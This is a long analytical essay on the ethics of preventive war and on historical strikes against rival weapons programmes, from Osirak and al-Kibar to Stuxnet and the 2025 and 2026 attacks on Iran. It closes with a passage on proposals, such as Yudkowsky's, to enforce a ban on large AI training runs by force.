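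The most contentious possibility is that an intention alone could justify a preventive attack. In a variant of the Paralysis Case, the enemy has decided to kill you once you are paralysed, but he has made no plans and written no diary. You nevertheless know his intention for certain. McMahan thinks you may still kill him first, because he is responsible for putting you in far greater danger by deciding to kill you. McMahan admits that this view is unorthodox, since courts do not convict people for intentions alone. It also has little practical use, because no one has an "intentionometer", his term for a device that would infallibly detect other people's intentions.

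The evidence is even worse when the enemy is a state, because its leaders disagree with one another and face pressures that outsiders cannot see. McMahan suggests counting how many predictions about the behaviour of states in last month's newspapers came true.

### The soldiers in their barracks

Even with perfect evidence about the leaders, a preventive war would be hard to justify, because most of the people killed in a war are not leaders. In an example that McMahan calls the Unmobilized Military, a government is secretly planning to start an unjust war in a year. Its soldiers know nothing about the plan and spend their days training. The leaders may be liable, but suppose that killing them would only bring equally dangerous successors to power, and that the only way to prevent the war is to attack the soldiers. It is unclear what the soldiers have done to deserve this.

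One argument for killing soldiers in a preventive war is that their state is liable to attack and they belong to it. McMahan rejects this because children belong to the state too, so the argument would support total war. Another argument is that the soldiers will attack later. But in a long war against a country with universal conscription, the same is true of students in their last years of high school, and it would be wrong to kill them. A third argument is that soldiers are disposed to obey unjust orders, but most people share that disposition. In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks, and most obeyed.

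The best answer McMahan can find is that the soldiers are partly responsible for the threat through a combination of choice and bad luck. They chose to join the army, or at least did not resist conscription, and so committed themselves to fight when ordered. Their leaders now happen to be preparing to order them into an unjust war. The soldiers know nothing about this and have done nothing wrong, so their liability would be what lawyers call "strict", meaning that it does not require fault.

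McMahan accepts the odd implication that someone who joined the army of a peaceful democracy for admirable reasons becomes liable when ministers he has never met start plotting aggression. A soldier who joined the army of an aggressive dictatorship is not liable if its leaders have quietly given up aggression. This is hard to reconcile with McMahan's principle that liability depends on choice and action, because the democracy's soldier chose to enlist years ago and has done nothing different since.

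The answer also does not cover soldiers who joined at gunpoint, would refuse to fight in an unjust war, or will have left the army before the war begins. An attacker cannot tell these soldiers from the rest, so it can be confident that it will deliberately kill some people who are not liable at all. The others are liable to different degrees. Soldiers who serve a dictatorship with a record of aggression could have expected unjust orders, so McMahan thinks they bear more responsibility than soldiers of a democracy with no such record. A threat just serious enough to justify attacking the dictatorship's soldiers would therefore not justify attacking the democracy's.

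McMahan therefore believes that a preventive war could be just in principle, but that in practice the burden of justifying one is "very difficult – though not impossible – to meet". Most real preventive wars would require killing people with little or no liability, which only the prospect of disaster could justify. Civilian engineers training a model for a rival government have not even promised to fight, so their liability would need a separate argument.

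### Doyle's four standards

While McMahan asks what would make an attack just, Michael Doyle, a political scientist and former UN official, asks what a government should have to show before it attacks. His book *Striking First* (2008), which shares its title with the RAND study, proposes standards between the Caroline test and the Bush administration's doctrine. Doyle thinks the Caroline test is too strict. He could find only one case that seemed to fit it, the Dutch action against Japan on 8 December 1941, and even that one is doubtful. He thinks the Bush doctrine is too loose, because if every state adopted it, they would all be attacking one another to forestall attacks.

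He has four standards, whose definitions the Cato Institute quotes in a review of the book:

- Lethality is the loss of life to expect if nobody removes the threat.
- Likelihood is the probability that the threat will materialise.
- Legitimacy covers the proportionality and necessity of the response, and whether the government has deliberated properly.
- Legality concerns the law on both sides, including whether the threatening state has broken it and how far the response keeps to it.

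Doyle's standards are meant to guide judgement, and he says they are not a recipe. He argues that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 a blockade of the island was justifiable but an invasion would not have been, because a blockade interferes much less with another country's sovereignty. He considers the 2003 invasion of Iraq unnecessary because UN sanctions were already working. Wachter reports in *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* that Doyle also thought an attack on Iran would have failed his standards on the information available at the time.

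Doyle also describes a case in which a preventive strike would be justified. A terrorist group that has already attacked American embassies acquires a nuclear weapon and says publicly that it will harm the United States. The country where it is based refuses to act. Doyle argues that the president should present the evidence to Congress and then to the UN Security Council. If a permanent member unreasonably vetoes action, the president may ask Congress for a declaration of war and carry out a strike designed to spare civilians. National and international commissions should then investigate the decision.

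Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, objected that a government could make almost anything fit these standards. In 2000 he had spent three days meeting with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il, who made many threats. Koh said a clever lawyer could have presented Kim as a lethal and likely danger and built a legal case for bombing him the next day, which would have been a terrible idea. Koh would rather ban unilateral attacks outright. A leader who felt compelled to attack anyway would have to plead necessity afterwards, like a driver who runs a red light to avoid hitting a bus full of children. Doyle replied that he would rather have the president argue the case before the attack than think up excuses after it.

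Both men accept that a leader might sometimes have to break the law. They disagree about whether published standards would restrain leaders or give them a ready-made justification, and philosophical argument can't settle that question.

McMahan agrees with most of what Doyle says but thinks the list needs a fifth standard, liability. A threat could be lethal and likely, and the response could be proportionate and as lawful as possible, even though the people killed had done nothing to make themselves liable. Legality comes closest to covering this problem, but it concerns what the state has done rather than what its soldiers have done.

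McMahan also explains well why the gap is easy to miss. Doyle's standards look sufficient because he mostly tests them on measures that avoid the hardest moral question. His examples include the sanctions against apartheid South Africa, the blockade of Cuba and the raid on Osirak, none of which was a preventive war or involved a deliberate attack on people who were clearly not liable.

### Luban's argument about rules

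A government that met McMahan's and Doyle's standards might still do harm by claiming a general right that other governments could use. *Preventive War* (2004), by the legal philosopher David Luban, examines this problem. Luban thinks the ban on striking first matters mainly because it prevents wars, and much less because it protects state sovereignty. He therefore asks what would happen if states generally believed they could attack to stop distant threats.

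Luban's answer draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on the fear of surprise attack. Under a general permission to strike first, Luban argues, either of two rivals may have to shoot the other in self-defence, because the other may be about to shoot for the same reason. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, works through the reasoning, starting with two rivals in a world where states rarely strike first and everyone regards doing so as wrong. Each can reasonably expect the other to wait, so each is safer waiting. If both believe that striking first is permissible, each has more reason to expect an attack, and therefore more reason to attack. Each also knows that the other is reasoning in the same way. The permission has therefore made the rivals real threats to each other, even though neither has become more hostile or better armed.

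This argument is stronger than the complaint that governments make mistakes, because it would hold even if both governments reasoned well. McMahan adds that governments would not apply the permission evenly. The Bush administration argued that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggression and a habit of making threats. All three were also true of the United States, but no American official would have accepted that Iraq therefore had a right to attack it.

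Luban allows a narrow exception for serious threats from rogue states under certain conditions. According to the abstract of Luban (2016), a Russian translation of part of the article, the exception does not cover threats to a country's rising standard of living, or threats whose gravity is unrelated to the deliberate acts of the state that would be attacked. The exception would therefore not permit attacking a country simply because it outgrows its neighbour.

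Shue explains why such an exception might not set off the spiral of fear. He calls some enemies "predatory", meaning that they will attack as soon as they can, whatever anyone else does. Announcing that you will strike them first gives them no new reason to attack. But everyone else must be sure that the threat isn't aimed at them, because a vague or changing list of targets gives states that had no plans to attack a reason to plan one.

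Shue thought the Bush administration had failed this requirement badly. He knew of no government then in power that was unconditionally committed to attacking the United States. After the invasion of Iraq, John Bolton, a senior American official, played down the question of whether Saddam Hussein had possessed banned weapons and pointed to Saddam's "coterie" of scientists. Shue guessed that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build a nuclear weapon. He also warned that even a truly predatory state might do something desperate if it knew an attack was coming.

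The exception therefore depends on who decides which states are rogues. Byrne reports that Luban thought one could reasonably suspect the United States of "veering toward rogue status". If Luban can say that about the country most likely to use his exception, other governments will say it too, and some will conclude that the exception permits attacks on America. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane would give the decision to international institutions that could hold the attacker to account. Without such a body, Luban's exception seems unlikely to stay narrow.

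### Rodin and the war with Iran

David Rodin, an Oxford philosopher, is less confident than Luban about the effects of rules. In a 2026 podcast interview with Gildea, *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, he agrees that a right to preventive war sounds destabilising, but says there is little good evidence either way and there are plausible arguments on the other side. He prefers to argue from rights. In his view, people begin with equal rights not to be attacked, and one person may use force against another only if that other person has first done something to upset this equality.

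In Rodin's view, whether you may use force depends little on how soon the harm will come. Suppose someone switches on a machine that will kill you in a year, and you can stop it only now. You may use force, because that person has already begun to attack you. Now suppose Rodin is having an affair with the wife of a violently jealous man, who is looking through her papers and is about to find a letter that reveals the affair. Rodin is nearly certain that the man will then try to kill him. Rodin may not kill the man first, because the man has only looked through some papers and has not yet begun to attack.

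McMahan could agree with both verdicts. The jealous man hasn't yet formed any intention to kill, so he is more like the five-year-old boy than like the enemy in the Paralysis Case. McMahan and Rodin disagree about someone who has firmly decided to kill but has done nothing about it yet. McMahan thinks that person can already be liable, while Rodin thinks liability requires a wrongful act.

Hostile states often declare their intentions and prepare for war, but Rodin argues that treating this as enough to meet his requirement leads to a "conspiracy paradox". If such declarations and preparations make a state liable to attack, then a state that announces a doctrine of preventive war and draws up plans under it is also liable, and its enemies could strike it first. Byrne quotes Rodin's point that planning for war is normal for any country with a standing army, so it can hardly make a country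 a legitimate target.

Luban rejects the paradox, and McMahan's theory suggests one way to do so. Under that theory, only planning an unjust attack makes a state liable, so if one country plans an unjust war and another plans to stop it, only the first is doing wrong. That seems to remove the contradiction, but it is little help to two governments that each believe the other started it. Rodin replies that long-standing rivals often escalate in step, so no one can identify the act that broke the symmetry between them. This is a serious problem, but it concerns how to know who is in the wrong and does not show that neither side is.

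Rodin applies this to the war that the United States began against Iran in 2026. Defenders of the war could say that Iran had shown intent by calling America the Great Satan for decades, and preparation by enriching uranium. Rodin accepts that Iran had sponsored attacks on Israel and sometimes on American troops, and that necessary and proportionate force to stop those attacks could be justified, but he thinks the war was quite different. Its aims were unclear, and seemed to combine regime change with stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. To justify it, the United States would have needed evidence that Iran had such weapons or was very close to having them, and that it was very likely to try to use them, and Rodin says "that evidence just doesn't exist".

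He also thinks the war was unnecessary, because the United States could have stayed in the nuclear deal negotiated under President Obama, which had limited enrichment and let inspectors in. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and a government that gives up a peaceful alternative can't easily claim it had no choice, especially if it could still have tried to negotiate another one. But necessity depends on the options available at the time, and by 2026 the old deal was no longer an option. The argument from necessity is therefore weaker than the argument from evidence, because it depends on whether Iran would have accepted a new deal.

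### Facts and principles

Walzer, McMahan, Doyle, Luban, Shue and Rodin would all forbid attacking a country merely because it was growing stronger. Doyle and Shue also condemn the invasion of Iraq. Doyle thinks the sanctions were working, and Shue stresses that Iraq was nowhere near being able to carry out the attack the invaders said they feared.

Many of their disagreements are about facts. Doyle and Koh disagree about how leaders would behave under published standards. Rodin doubts that anyone knows whether a permissive rule would cause more wars, while Luban and Shue think the danger is clear. Any of them might change their mind about a particular enemy if they learned whether it could be deterred.

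If everyone had McMahan's intentionometer and perfectly reliable forecasts of war, the remaining disagreements would be about principle. Walzer's complaint about unreliable calculations would disappear, and Luban's objection would lose much of its force, because rivals could see that they had nothing to fear from each other. But suppose the forecast showed that a country would start a terrible war in ten years, although nobody there had yet thought of it. A consequentialist would attack if that saved enough lives. McMahan would say that the attack wronged everyone it killed, and that only averting a disaster could justify it. Rodin would deny that it was self-defence. If the country's leaders had already decided to attack but had done nothing more, and their soldiers knew nothing of the decision, McMahan would hold the leaders liable and Rodin would not.

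## What happened when states attacked, or left alone, rival weapons programmes?

No government has had a reliable forecast of war, but several have attacked a rival's weapons programme anyway, and others seriously considered it but did not attack. Nearly all of these cases involve nuclear weapons, and most are old enough that one can compare what a government feared and knew with what it did and what followed.

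### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

Between August 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and some people wanted it to use this lead while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy an unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Supporters of an early war predicted that once the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, it would eventually attack or use the threat of attack to get its way, and that fighting it then would be far worse.

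American officials knew very little about the Soviet programme. Groves thought the Soviets might need twenty years. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and didn't know where most of the Soviet facilities were. It therefore had the fewest bombs and knew the least about its targets in the years when an attack would have been safest.

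Calls for war grew louder after the Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Days later Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. The Truman administration disowned Matthews, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. NSC 68, a secret policy paper from the same year, predicted that the Soviets would have 200 bombs by mid-1954 but still advised against striking first. It argued that a surprise attack probably wouldn't force a surrender, that the Soviet army could respond by overrunning much of Europe, and that many Americans would find the attack repugnant.

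The idea of preventive war came back in 1954, when a military study group suggested bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real threat. President Eisenhower had privately wondered the year before whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. He decided against it, and by the end of 1954 American policy formally ruled out preventive war.

The advocates of preventive war were right that the Soviet arsenal would become enormous, but the Soviet Union never used it. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, restraint was very dangerous, even though war was avoided. But the advocates proposed starting a war to prevent one that might never happen, and theirs would have begun with atomic bombs on Soviet territory and probably spread across Europe.

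### China before its 1964 test

Kennedy faced a smaller version of the same problem with China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a history based on declassified documents, cites an adviser's recollection that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. The State Department worried less about a Chinese attack than about Asian governments, which might loosen their ties with Washington and accommodate China as the rising power. The well-connected columnist Stewart Alsop wrote about the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and called the destruction of China's facilities a "technically easy problem".

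Attacking China's nuclear programme would not have been easy, because American intelligence was poor. The CIA expected a test in 1963, and *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), a collection of documents, includes an Air Force memo suggesting that it might come as early as late 1961. The test came in October 1964. China's first bomb used enriched uranium, but analysts had assumed it would use plutonium, as every other nuclear power's first bomb had, and they suspected that a fuel plant at Baotou was a plutonium reactor.

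Kennedy's officials first tried to recruit the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China, against China's nuclear programme, but Soviet leaders rebuffed them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear strikes, and in December 1963 they finished a plan for a conventional air attack. The CIA considered sabotage by commandos from Taiwan. Burr and Richelson point out that the administration was exploring force before anyone had thoroughly analysed what a Chinese bomb would change.

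Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in a 1963 analysis that because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, China would want its bombs mainly to deter an attack and would remain cautious. In April 1964 he completed a second study, on attacking China's nuclear facilities. He thought that destroying them would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's, but estimated that it would delay China's programme by only four or five years. He also thought that the Americans might not have found all the targets, and that China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought Johnson had underrated both the danger of a Chinese bomb and the benefit of an attack to non-proliferation. He pointed out that losing two or three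 of its biggest cities would devastate the United States far more than a similar loss would devastate China.

By September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear programme without Soviet help. Robert Johnson's study may have helped persuade them, but the president also had an election in November and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

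China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not turn on its neighbours as Kennedy had feared. President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after China's first nuclear test. Burr and Richelson think few people would now dispute that an attack would have done far more harm than good. The worry about proliferation proved sounder, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan followed in 1998. But an attack that delayed China's programme by four or five years might only have postponed India's decision, and it would have given China a grievance.

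### Osirak, 1981

Supporters of preventive strikes cite Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor more often than any other case. Iraq had bought the reactor from France, and in 1975 Saddam Hussein publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam would not hesitate to use such a weapon against Israel. The raid also seemed like the last good chance partly because of an approaching Israeli election. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*, Begin feared that a new government would shelve the plan if his party lost.

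The danger posed by the Osiraq reactor depended on how much plutonium it could make. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects the estimates, which differ by a factor of eight. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | About 8 kg | Between 7 and 8 months |
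| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in late 1979 | About 2 kg | 2 years and 6 months |
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq could have reached these rates only by evading inspection, and the US Congressional Research Service thought that even then a single warhead would most likely take ten to thirty years. Evasion would have been hard. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods some 1,200 times to get enough plutonium for one bomb. France would also have noticed the extra demand for fuel and could have cut off the supply. These arrangements had weaknesses. Iraq had kept the international inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, though some of the French stayed and the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

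On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in under two minutes. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor had delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme by as much as fifteen years. Many American officials came to believe that the raid had saved them from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter disagrees, because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium and inspections would probably have caught any attempt. Saddam also increased his commitment to the bomb after the raid.

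*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor had mixed effects. The raid forced Iraq to give up on a plutonium reactor and enrich uranium instead, which was slower and more difficult. But it also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Although that programme was grossly inefficient, ten years later it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

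The usual figures for the Iraqi programme's growth, which Reiter and the encyclopedia article *Operation Opera* both repeat, come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected. Hamza said that the programme had 400 people and $400 million before the raid, and 7,000 people and $10 billion afterwards. These numbers need some caution because he also gave a figure of 12,000 staff within six years, which appears in Ford's thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, and his public statements about whether inspections could have worked were inconsistent. Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion rests on the change in what the Iraqi scientists were trying to do, so it does not depend on Hamza's exact numbers.

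Supporters of the raid can answer that Saddam already wanted a bomb. According to Reiter, in December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build one, so a secret programme might have followed even without the raid. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that Iraq had not organised itself to carry out such an order until Israel attacked. That seems the better reading of the 1980s, though nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor and more time. Iraq failed to get the bomb because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, which no Israeli planner could have counted on.

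That war also showed how well Iraq had hidden the new programme. The American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when the war began, but UN inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

### The invasion of Iraq, 2003

American intelligence agencies had missed a real Iraqi programme before 1991, which made them more willing to believe in one that did not exist. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Bush administration feared that Saddam would use such weapons or pass them to terrorists.

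There was good evidence against this, especially on the nuclear question. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the nuclear judgement. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. American investigators then searched the country for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

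About 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died by the time American forces left Iraq in 2011. Defenders of the war can argue that it discouraged weapons programmes elsewhere. Libya gave up its programmes in December 2003, and Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme only until that year, according to the UN and Western governments cited in *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The timing suggests that the war may have contributed, but Libya had been negotiating with the West for years, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. These possible benefits also had little to do with the reason for the invasion, which was a threat that Iraq did not pose.

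### Syria, 2007

Early in 2007, Israel obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. American intelligence concluded from them that Syria was building a reactor there with North Korean help. The Israelis feared that Syria would use it to make plutonium for bombs. American analysts had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because nobody had found the other facilities it would need, and President Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb the site.

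On 6 September 2007 Israel, acting alone, bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA concluded in 2011 had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, and its silence allowed the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, to act as though nothing important had happened. Syria cleared away the ruins, did not retaliate and never rebuilt it.

Judged by its results, this is the strongest case for a preventive strike. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli analysis named after the policy of denying enemies nuclear weapons, warns that such raids can fail, bring sanctions or lead to war, but none of these happened here. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests this is because a state with only the beginnings of a programme may find it too expensive to start again and may struggle to find another foreign supplier.

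Supporters also note that Islamic State later seized the surrounding region and might have captured the reactor if it had still been standing. Even without the raid, however, Syria might have failed to use the reactor to make a bomb, or inspectors might have exposed it first. The raid clearly destroyed the reactor, but it is much less certain that it prevented a nuclear weapon.

### Stuxnet and the Iranian centrifuges

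Iran's programme was much further along than Syria's. By the late 2000s Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz in thousands of centrifuges, which spin the material at high speed to concentrate the isotope a bomb needs. American officials feared that Iran would build a bomb and that Israel would start a war to prevent it. They knew a good deal about Natanz because IAEA inspectors visited regularly and reported the number of centrifuges.

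The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's centrifuges while hiding the cause from their operators. It came to light in 2010, after spreading to computers in many other countries. By then, Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

Stuxnet killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and it did not start a war. Some American officials believed it had set Iran's programme back by eighteen months to two years. Outside analysts doubted the delay was that long, because Iran kept producing enriched uranium throughout. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The 2015 nuclear agreement did far more to limit the programme than the sabotage had, cutting the number of centrifuges to about 6,000 and removing nearly all of Iran's enriched uranium.

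The agreement weakened after the United States withdrew in 2018. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent purity, much closer than before to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Iran presented the decision as a response to the explosion, but the explosion was hardly the only cause, since Iran was already breaking the agreement's limits.

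### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to IAEA figures reported in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a bomb. The IAEA, which then had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites, said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. Both could be true, because a country can acquire most of what it needs for a bomb without deciding to build one.

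Over twelve days, Israel and then the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the plants.

But Iran stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites, so they could no longer say what had happened to the uranium. Iran had also declared a fourth plant to the IAEA on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where the agency thinks Iran also keeps much of its most highly enriched uranium.

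### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a much longer war. Trump named preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon as one of its main objectives. The attackers knew less than they had the year before, because no one had inspected the bombed sites in between.

Attacks hit Iran's nuclear sites again, but Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) found that three months of war had made no major difference to the agency's assessment. The bombing may still have had an effect, because an agency without access may have nothing new to report. In August, Jakes's *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* (2026) reported that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. Iran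 appeared to have kept enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for nine or ten bombs, which it could make ready within weeks.

The estimate of a few weeks assumes that Iran has working centrifuges for the last stage of enrichment. Defenders of the strikes can fairly say that the uranium is less dangerous now because the plants where Iran used to do this are wrecked. Iran may need a long time to make a bomb if the fourth plant is empty or buried, but if it is running, the strikes may have left intact the part of the programme that now matters most.

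The war has not produced a settlement that would answer the question. The United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal in June, and Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said this pledge would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). In October the American vice president was still naming conditions for ending the war. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

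Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that bombing a country as advanced as Iran could make it build a bomb sooner, drive its programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb, so the most serious of these predictions has not come true. But inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium, and Trump's 2025 claim of success no longer held by the end of the winter.

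### What the statistics can and cannot show

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities. Braut-Hegghammer, writing in 2011, counted only three discriminate attacks on them: Osirak, al-Kibar, and the wartime raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway. Most of the difference comes from attacks during wider wars, such as the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Both counts leave very few cases to generalise from.

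Attacks that states planned but did not carry out provide more evidence. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, then tested which circumstances made this more likely.

A history of violent conflict between the two states was one of them. Its coefficient was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so a result this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance. The size of the effect is much less certain, as the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.9 to 4.8. According to a record of Fuhrmann and Kreps's study, a team led by Fox reproduced the coefficient in 2020 from the original data and code. The reproduction confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether a different model would give the same answer.

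Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no support for the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters such attacks. States seem willing to risk both when a particular rival frightens them enough. But their cases include plans as well as attacks, and these risks may matter most when a government decides whether to carry out a plan. American officials seriously planned an attack on China's programme, then stopped, partly because they worried about a wider war. The finding may therefore be a better guide to why governments plan attacks than to why they carry them out.

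The study explains when states attack, not whether attacks work. Success is harder to measure because governments do not choose their targets at random. Suppose ten countries have weapons programmes. Two depend on a single exposed reactor, and a strike would delay each by five years. The other eight are spread over hidden sites, and a strike would delay each by six months. If states bomb only the two easy targets, the average delay in the historical record will be five years. Strikes on all ten would cause an average delay of about seventeen months. A government that relied on the record would therefore expect more than three times the average delay across all ten programmes.

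There is also a bias in the other direction, which makes strikes look less effective than they would be against less determined rivals. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states attack the rivals that frighten them most, and those may tend to be the most determined ones, which are more likely to rebuild. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

No one knows what would have happened without the strikes. Sweden, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan all gave up nuclear weapons programmes or ambitions without being bombed. Syria might have done the same without Israel's raid, and Iraq might have started its secret programme even without the Osirak raid, so the raids may not deserve the credit or blame they get.

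### The features that mattered

The results depended mostly on whether the programme relied on a single site, whether the attacker could see the target, whether the victim retaliated, and whether the attacker could strike again.

| Case | Single site | Visible target | Retaliation | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 (no attack) | No | Partly, and analysts misread some of it | Officials feared it against Taiwan or US bases | Doubtful, as China would probably have rebuilt underground |
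| Osirak, 1981 | Yes | Yes | None | Poor, once Iraq had moved to hidden sites |
| Syria, 2007 | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes | None | Not needed |
| Stuxnet | Mostly | Yes, through inspectors' reports | No military response | Poor, once Iran had discovered the method |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | No | Much less so after inspections stopped | Missile attacks | Possible, but with worse information |

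Destroying a single site matters most when the country cannot replace it. Iraq and Syria each lost their only important reactor, but Iraq had the money and scientists to try another route to a bomb. Whether the victim retaliated depended partly on circumstances outside the attacker's control, such as Iraq's war with Iran, and partly on whether the victim could ignore the attack without humiliation, as Syria's Assad did.

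Attackers knew most about Osirak, Natanz and Iran's declared plants because inspectors or foreign technicians were working there. That makes a strike harder to justify, because those same people offered a way to watch the programme without bombing it. In Iran, the bombing ended their access.

Most strikes only delay a programme. To prevent a weapon permanently, an attacker must be able to find and hit whatever the other side builds next, or use the delay to reach an agreement. Finding the new programme is usually harder after the first attack, because the other side now has a strong reason to hide it.

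## Who proposes force against rival AI projects, and on what terms?

Since 2023, several writers have proposed using force against AI projects, much as states have used it against nuclear reactors and centrifuges. Some want to stop everyone, including their own country, from building superintelligence, while others mainly want to keep a rival from building it first.

### A ban enforced by airstrike

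The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, published in TIME magazine in March 2023. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of superintelligence. An open letter had just asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and Yudkowsky thought it asked for far too little. He believed that building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

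He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the largest computing clusters, limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and track sales of advanced chips. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a broken ban. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some readers thought he was calling for nuclear first strikes or for private attacks on AI companies, but he rejected both readings.

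Yudkowsky did not explain who would decide that a cluster was dangerous enough to bomb, how good the evidence would have to be, or what to try first. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, were a little more specific in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would forbid anyone to run more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If a country defied the ban, other governments would first tell it plainly that they feared for their lives. If it still refused to stop, they would turn to sabotage or conventional strikes, even if it had nuclear weapons.

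This justification depends heavily on the prediction of extinction. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, an attack that risked nuclear war could be the safer choice, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at ten per cent faces a closer decision and would want to know much more about whether the attack would work.

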